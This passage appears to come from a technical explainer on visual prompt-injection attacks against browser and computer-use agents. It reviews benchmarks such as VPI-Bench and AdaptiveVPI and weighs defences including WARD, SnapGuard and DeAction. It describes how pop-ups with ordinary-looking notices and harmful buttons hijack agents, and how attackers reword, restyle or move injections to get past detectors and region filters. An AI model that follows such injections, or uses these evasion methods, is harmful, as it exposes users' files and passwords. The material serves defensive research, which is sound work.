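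If an agent asks for approval often, people can start approving its requests without reading them. The University of Washington researchers cite earlier studies in which users didn't reliably notice or act on warnings, and expect repeated prompts to make users behave less securely.

INTACT would have interrupted 112 of the 1,091 tasks to ask for the user's approval even when there was no attack. In 58 of these, the request concerned a cookie or consent dialog, and in another 22, INTACT had mistaken the site's own content for a third party's. If one task in 1,000 included an attack of the kind Iqbal tested, then out of 10,000 tasks, about 1,026 would produce harmless requests and about one would produce a malicious request. Someone who had approved hundreds of cookie dialogs might well approve the session notice too.

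DeAction avoids many of these interruptions by sending feedback to the agent when it flags an action. It flagged 15.9% of steps on harmless tasks, though some of those steps were probably mistakes by the agent. Across all the live tests, the agent corrected 78% of the flagged actions after feedback. The user still has to wait, because DeAction took an average of 7.2 seconds of each 28.1-second step, which adds almost two minutes to a 15-step task.

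A cheaper version of DeAction used smaller models for the fast check and the history. In the offline test, this reduced the estimated cost per step from $0.0107 to $0.0037 with little change in accuracy. In the live tests, the attack success rate was 8% for each of the three agents, compared with 2–6% for the original version. With only 50 tasks, the difference is one to three attacks per agent.

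Another way to reduce interruptions is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied what influences people's permission decisions and trained a model to predict them, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab. For the session notice, such a model would need the button's destination as well as the user's past choices, because a user who always signs in to the booking site has not agreed to give the same password to an unknown party.

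## What happens when the attacker rewords or moves the injection

Most tests of these defences use injections that don't change in response to the defence, but a real attacker can adapt. If a detector flags the session notice on the booking page, the attacker can reword it. If a filter covers only the top of the page, the attacker can look for a space further down.

### Fixed attacks in VPI-Bench

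VPI-Bench is a fixed test. Cao and colleagues wrote all 306 attacks in advance and put them in pop-ups on copies of Amazon, Booking and BBC pages, in chat messages on Messenger, and in emails. About 72% of the attacks need access to the user's computer, for example to delete a file, and the rest need only a browser. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Their verdicts on completion matched human labels 95% of the time. These are the completion rates for four of the eight agents:

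| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, CUA | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, CUA | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, BUA | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, BUA | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline figures, 51% for CUAs and 100% for BUAs, are each the worst result for one model on one site. Cao and colleagues credit the lower CUA rates to Anthropic's safety training and to an extra defence layer in its software. That may be part of the reason, but the two kinds of agent faced different attacks, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse on Messenger as a CUA than as a BUA.

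The user's request also changed the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending, so an instruction to send something looks less out of place. An attacker who can guess the user's task can choose a request that resembles it.

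### Pop-ups with an ordinary message

The pop-ups in VPI-Bench openly state what the attacker wants, such as finding a file and uploading it. Zhang and colleagues tested several newer defences against these pop-ups, with a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the agent. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced the BUA's completion rate to zero. Without a defence, the BUA attempted 98.8% of the attacks but completed 35.1%. It completed 59 of the 63 runs that required only an upload, but just one of the 108 that also required it to delete or edit a file.

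On those results alone, three defences appear to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues then used their own benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, whose pop-ups show an ordinary message, such as the session notice, but have a button that leads somewhere harmful. They combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three outcomes (a download, a sign-in form or a permission page) into 180 pages for each kind of agent, 360 in all, and ran each page three times.

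These pop-ups compromised the undefended agents in 92.0% of CUA runs and 89.3% of BUA runs. The larger WARD model barely reduced these rates, to 91.5% and 87.0%, even though the attacker had not yet adapted to any defence. WARD had stopped every explicit VPI-Bench pop-up that could have led to a compromise.

WARD's training may explain the failure. Cao and colleagues trained WARD against an attacker that revised its injections, but a validating model discarded every candidate it didn't judge to be a genuine malicious injection. It might have discarded notices with harmless wording and a harmful address, so WARD's training may have included few of them.

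### Letting the attacker revise the pop-up

In the adaptive test, a language model revised each pop-up's text and the page backgrounds in response to the defence's feedback, for up to ten rounds. The attacker had a description of the defence but no access to its weights. The compromise rates for the main defences were:

| Defence | CUA, fixed | CUA, adaptive | BUA, fixed | BUA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
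| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD-0.8B | 92.0% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

The mean compromise rate under adaptation was 91.87% across all ten CUA configurations and 91.99% across all eleven BUA configurations. Adaptation accounts for only a small part of those figures. The fixed pop-ups already averaged 78.2% and 81.4%, because most of the defences barely reacted to them. Three simple detectors raised no alarms. One of them missed the injected words because it reads only the page's text, and the words appeared only in the screenshot.

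The effect of adaptation is clearest in defences that had seemed to work, such as SnapGuard, which lost most of its protection when the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms had come from its check for unusually plain images, and the plainness came from blank borders and empty sign-in pages, not from the injections. An attacker who controls a page's background can make the image less plain without changing the injected message.

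The three stages of hijacking show where SnapGuard was stopping the attack before the attacker adapted it. On the CUA, 76.7% of the fixed runs that involved an attacker's page still reached it (diversion), but the agent interacted with the page in none of them (engagement), because SnapGuard flagged the plain page on arrival. After adaptation, 90.8% reached the page and 83.3% interacted with it. Not every run that stops between these two stages can be credited to a defence, because even with no defence, the BUA reached the attacker's page and then did nothing there in 15.3% of the runs that involved one.

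DeAction and In-Context Defense remained partly effective against the attacks they were designed to catch. On the BUA, DeAction held the adaptive compromise rate on permission pages to 43.3%, because granting a permission is rarely relevant to a task such as finding a cheap television. On the CUA, In-Context Defense, whose worked examples include refusals to enter a password, held the rate on sign-in pages to 46.7%. Both did much worse on the other outcomes. For a CUA that faces the session notice on the booking page, these results suggest using In-Context Defense, but an attacker who made the notice's button start a download would avoid most of that protection.

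### False alarms and a retrained detector

Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms on 20 harmless pages, ten of them with an ordinary cookie banner, running each agent three times per page. DeAction interrupted 43 of the 60 BUA runs (72%) and 5 of the 60 CUA runs with false alarms. The other detectors raised none. DeAction still let 70.4% of the fixed attacks on the BUA succeed.

Some of this comes from the test ending a run at the first flagged action, whereas DeAction normally sends feedback to the agent and lets it try something else. In its developers' tests, DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps on harmless tasks. If each step carried that risk independently, a run of eight steps, the BUA's limit here, would have a 75% chance of at least one flag. The BUA figure is therefore about what we would expect from those earlier tests, although the CUA figure is much lower.

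A defender can adapt too. Zhang and colleagues retrained the larger WARD model on their attack pages, and its compromise rate fell to 0% on both agents. They then replaced the malicious messages with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations:

| Measure | WARD-2B | Retrained WARD-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise rate, CUA | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Compromise rate, BUA | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, CUA | 1.1% | 38.9% |
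| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, BUA | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, CUA | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, BUA | 0.0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector seems to have learned partly to distrust pop-ups in general. That is hard to avoid when a malicious session notice and a genuine one can have the same words and differ only in an address that the screenshot doesn't show. More training on screenshots can't teach the detector to tell such notices apart.

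The 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison uses WARD's results on the fixed pages, and Zhang and colleagues report no new adaptive attack on the retrained model. They also don't mention holding out any pages for the test, so the detector may have trained on the pages it later caught.

### How far the AdaptiveVPI figures reach

Qwen3-VL-8B, which served both as the agent and as the model that revised the attacks, is much smaller than the models behind commercial agents. Pages that had compromised it in at least two of three runs also compromised two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, at average rates between 83.9% and 94.7%, depending on the model and the kind of agent. Selecting pages that had already succeeded favours the attacker, and the test included no large closed model.

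The pages also made the attack easier. Each pop-up had one button and lay over a picture of the website, so the agent had little else to press. On a live booking site, an agent might close the pop-up or scroll past it and keep comparing rooms.

The researchers tested the detectors and DeAction by replaying recordings of the undefended agent and stopping each one at the first alarm. This fairly measures how often a detector reacts in time, but it leaves out DeAction's corrections, which are central to its design. The researchers also replaced DeAction's guard model with Qwen3-VL-8B. DeAction's developers had used far stronger models and reported that only 2–6% of attacks succeeded, though those attacks used visible malicious instructions. Nobody has tested the original configuration against these pop-ups, so the rates of 74.1% and 88.3% apply only to DeAction with a weak guard model.

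The attacker had at most ten attempts per page, and a more patient one might do better. But the test counted any text typed into the false sign-in form as a compromise, whether or not it was a real password, which could overstate the attacker's success.

In AdaptiveVPI, the attacker could change the pop-up's title, body text, button label and backgrounds, but not its position. AdaptiveVPI therefore measures how well defences withstand rewording and restyling, and gives no evidence about what an attacker gains by moving the pop-up.

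### Why a fixed test is only a lower bound

A defence has to withstand the best attack available against it. If *A* is the set of attacks open to the attacker and *D* is the defence, the figure that matters is

ASR\*(*D*) = max ASR(*a*, *D*), over all *a* in *A*

A fixed benchmark includes only a few members of *A*, usually ones written before the defence existed. Its result cannot exceed the true maximum, and the test does not show how far below the maximum it is.

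In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from extracting harmful content. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient methods, and also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

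Every type of defence in the study failed against the adaptive search. Two methods that make the user's task more prominent in the prompt had attack success rates as low as 1% against a standard set of attacks, but above 95% against the adaptive search. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screen text, three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%. However, the attacker received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which is more feedback than someone planting an injection on a booking site would normally get.

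Many of the messages that got past the detectors were not obviously harmful. One looked like a routine notice about company policy. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector that sees such messages out of context can't catch them without also flagging many more harmless ones. The retrained WARD makes the same trade-off with pop-ups instead of text.

On a selected subset of the tests, the human contestants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. AdaptiveVPI used only automated attacks. However, Nasr and colleagues tested agents and models that worked with text, and they deliberately set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. Their results show that someone can break these defences, but not how much effort it would take against a particular browser agent. They still recommend detectors as a low-resource way to stop unsophisticated attacks, which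 make up most of the injections researchers have so far found on the public web.

The same caution applies to the defences that *Repeat-After-Me* reports. The paper refined its lines of text against undefended models, then tested the same images with a defence added. Halving an image's resolution and enlarging it again reduced the ASR from 47% to 4% for GPT-5.5, but only to 25% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Giving the model a separate transcript of the image's text, with a warning before and after it, reduced the ASR to 21% for GPT-5.5, 6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The paper notes that the attacker was not allowed to adapt to any of these defences. Against Claude Opus 4.7, the best ready-made lines had achieved an ASR of 6%, and refinement raised it to 47%, so an attacker who refined the lines again with the defence in place might regain much of the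 lost ASR.

### Blocking the top of the image

Position is one more thing an attacker can change. *Repeat-After-Me* found that a planted line worked best at the top of the image, which might suggest filtering the top and leaving the rest alone. Suppose such a filter worked perfectly and no injection at the top ever reached the model. The attacker would move the line to the best position still open:

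| Model | Top | Best position left open | Gain from blocking the top | Drop from the top to the average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 18% (centre) | 29 points | 38 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 14% (left) | 33 points | 40 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85% | 63% (centre) | 22 points | 37 points |

The average in the last column is the right measure only if the attacker chooses among the remaining positions at random, and an attacker who tests the agent first has no reason to do that. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the average overstates the benefit by 15 points.

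More generally, let *P* be all the positions open to an attacker and *B* the ones that a filter blocks. The filter's worth is

*V*(*B*) = max ASR(*p*) over all *p* in *P* − max ASR(*p*) over *p* in *P* outside *B*

Against an attacker who can move the injection, a region filter lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by the difference between the ASR at the attacker's best position and the ASR at the best position left open. If the filter misses the best position, it doesn't lower the ASR at all, however much of the rest it covers. For example, blocking the centre, left and right of the image but not the top would leave all three ASRs unchanged.

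Placement sensitivity, the gap between the best and worst positions, is therefore a poor guide to how much a region filter can help. It sets an upper limit on that benefit, but the attacker never has to use the worst position. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest placement sensitivity of the three models, at 49 points, but would gain the least from blocking the top.

The rule also limits how much a more accurate filter helps in one region. If a filter catches a share *r* of the injections at the top, and catches strong and weak ones equally often, the ASR there falls to (1 − *r*) times its old value. Once that is below the ASR at the next-best position, the attacker moves, and further improvement at the top doesn't help. The filter reaches this point when it catches 62% of injections for Claude Opus 4.7, 70% for GPT-5.5 and only 26% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. After that, the defender would gain more by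 covering a second region, which is the centre for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro and the left for GPT-5.5.

The same calculation works for parts of a page. On the copy of LinkedIn that Korgul and colleagues used, injections in the "About" section succeeded in 59% of trials when the user had mentioned that section. The next-best place, the recommendations, reached 20%, so blocking the "About" section would lower the attacker's best success rate by 39 percentage points. When the user had not mentioned the section, the rates were 52% and 29%, so the reduction would be 23 points. In the first case, though, the defence would block the section the user had asked the agent to read.

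### When the attacker also rewrites the text for its new place

The figures of 18%, 14% and 63% may be too low. The researchers may have refined the lines for the top and then moved them without refining them again, whereas an attacker who had to use the centre would refine the line there.

The rule should therefore use the highest ASR that any wording *w* can reach at each position:

ASR\*(*p*) = max ASR(*w*, *p*), over all *w*

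Using these rates instead of the measured ones could greatly reduce the estimated gain from blocking the top. If a newly refined line in the centre reached 35% against Claude Opus 4.7, the gain would fall from 29 points to 12. But there may be no wording that does well in the centre, and the original estimate would then stand. Repeating the whole search at each position would settle this.

Liu and colleagues' optimised image shows how misleading a test can be when the attack isn't retrained. The image worked only at the coordinate it was trained for, so a filter over that spot would appear to give a 92-point improvement. But the attacker chose the coordinate before training and could presumably have chosen another. If an image trained for a neighbouring position worked equally well there, the filter would not stop an attacker who retrained.

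Which positions are tested also matters, because an untested one could turn out to be the attacker's best remaining option. *Repeat-After-Me* tried the top, centre, left and right, but not the bottom, and Guo and colleagues found that injections in text sources tended to work best at the end.

An attacker may also be able to use more than one position. With the top blocked, lines in the other three places succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on 18, 1 and 7 of the 100 tasks. An attacker who tried each place in turn would succeed on 18 tasks if these overlapped completely and 26 if they didn't overlap at all. For GPT-5.5 the range is 14 to 20. Putting lines in all three places at once might work better, but the repetition could also make the model more likely to reject them.

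The attacker can also choose when the agent sees the injection. Cao and colleagues placed malicious emails and messages so that they appeared either in the agent's first screenshot or only later. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to the early ones and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to the late ones, but both models often followed either kind. A defence that checked only the first page an agent opens, or only the top of an inbox, would therefore leave the attacker other effective places for the injection.

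### Attackers who can't choose their position

The rule assumes that the attacker chooses where the injection goes. An attacker who buys a particular ad slot or can draw a pop-up over the page has that choice, but a hotel owner whose listing moves up and down the search results does not. Zhang and colleagues designed the Chameleon attack for this last case. They assume the attacker can neither control nor reliably predict where an image will appear.

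The average success rate across positions is the right measure for that attacker. If *q*(*p*) is the probability that the content appears at position *p*, the expected success rate is the sum of *q*(*p*) × ASR(*p*), and a perfect filter removes the terms for the positions it blocks. If a line of text were equally likely to land in any of the four positions in *Repeat-After-Me*, its expected ASR against Claude Opus 4.7 would be about 18%, and blocking the top would reduce that to 6.5%. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, blocking the top would reduce the rate from 57% to 36%.

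Few attackers depend entirely on the layout, however. A hotelier can often pay for a promoted listing, and a seller can upload many products and wait for one to reach a good position. Training an image for many placements, as Chameleon does, also makes the layout matter less. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect would do better to plan for an injection in the best position still open to attackers.
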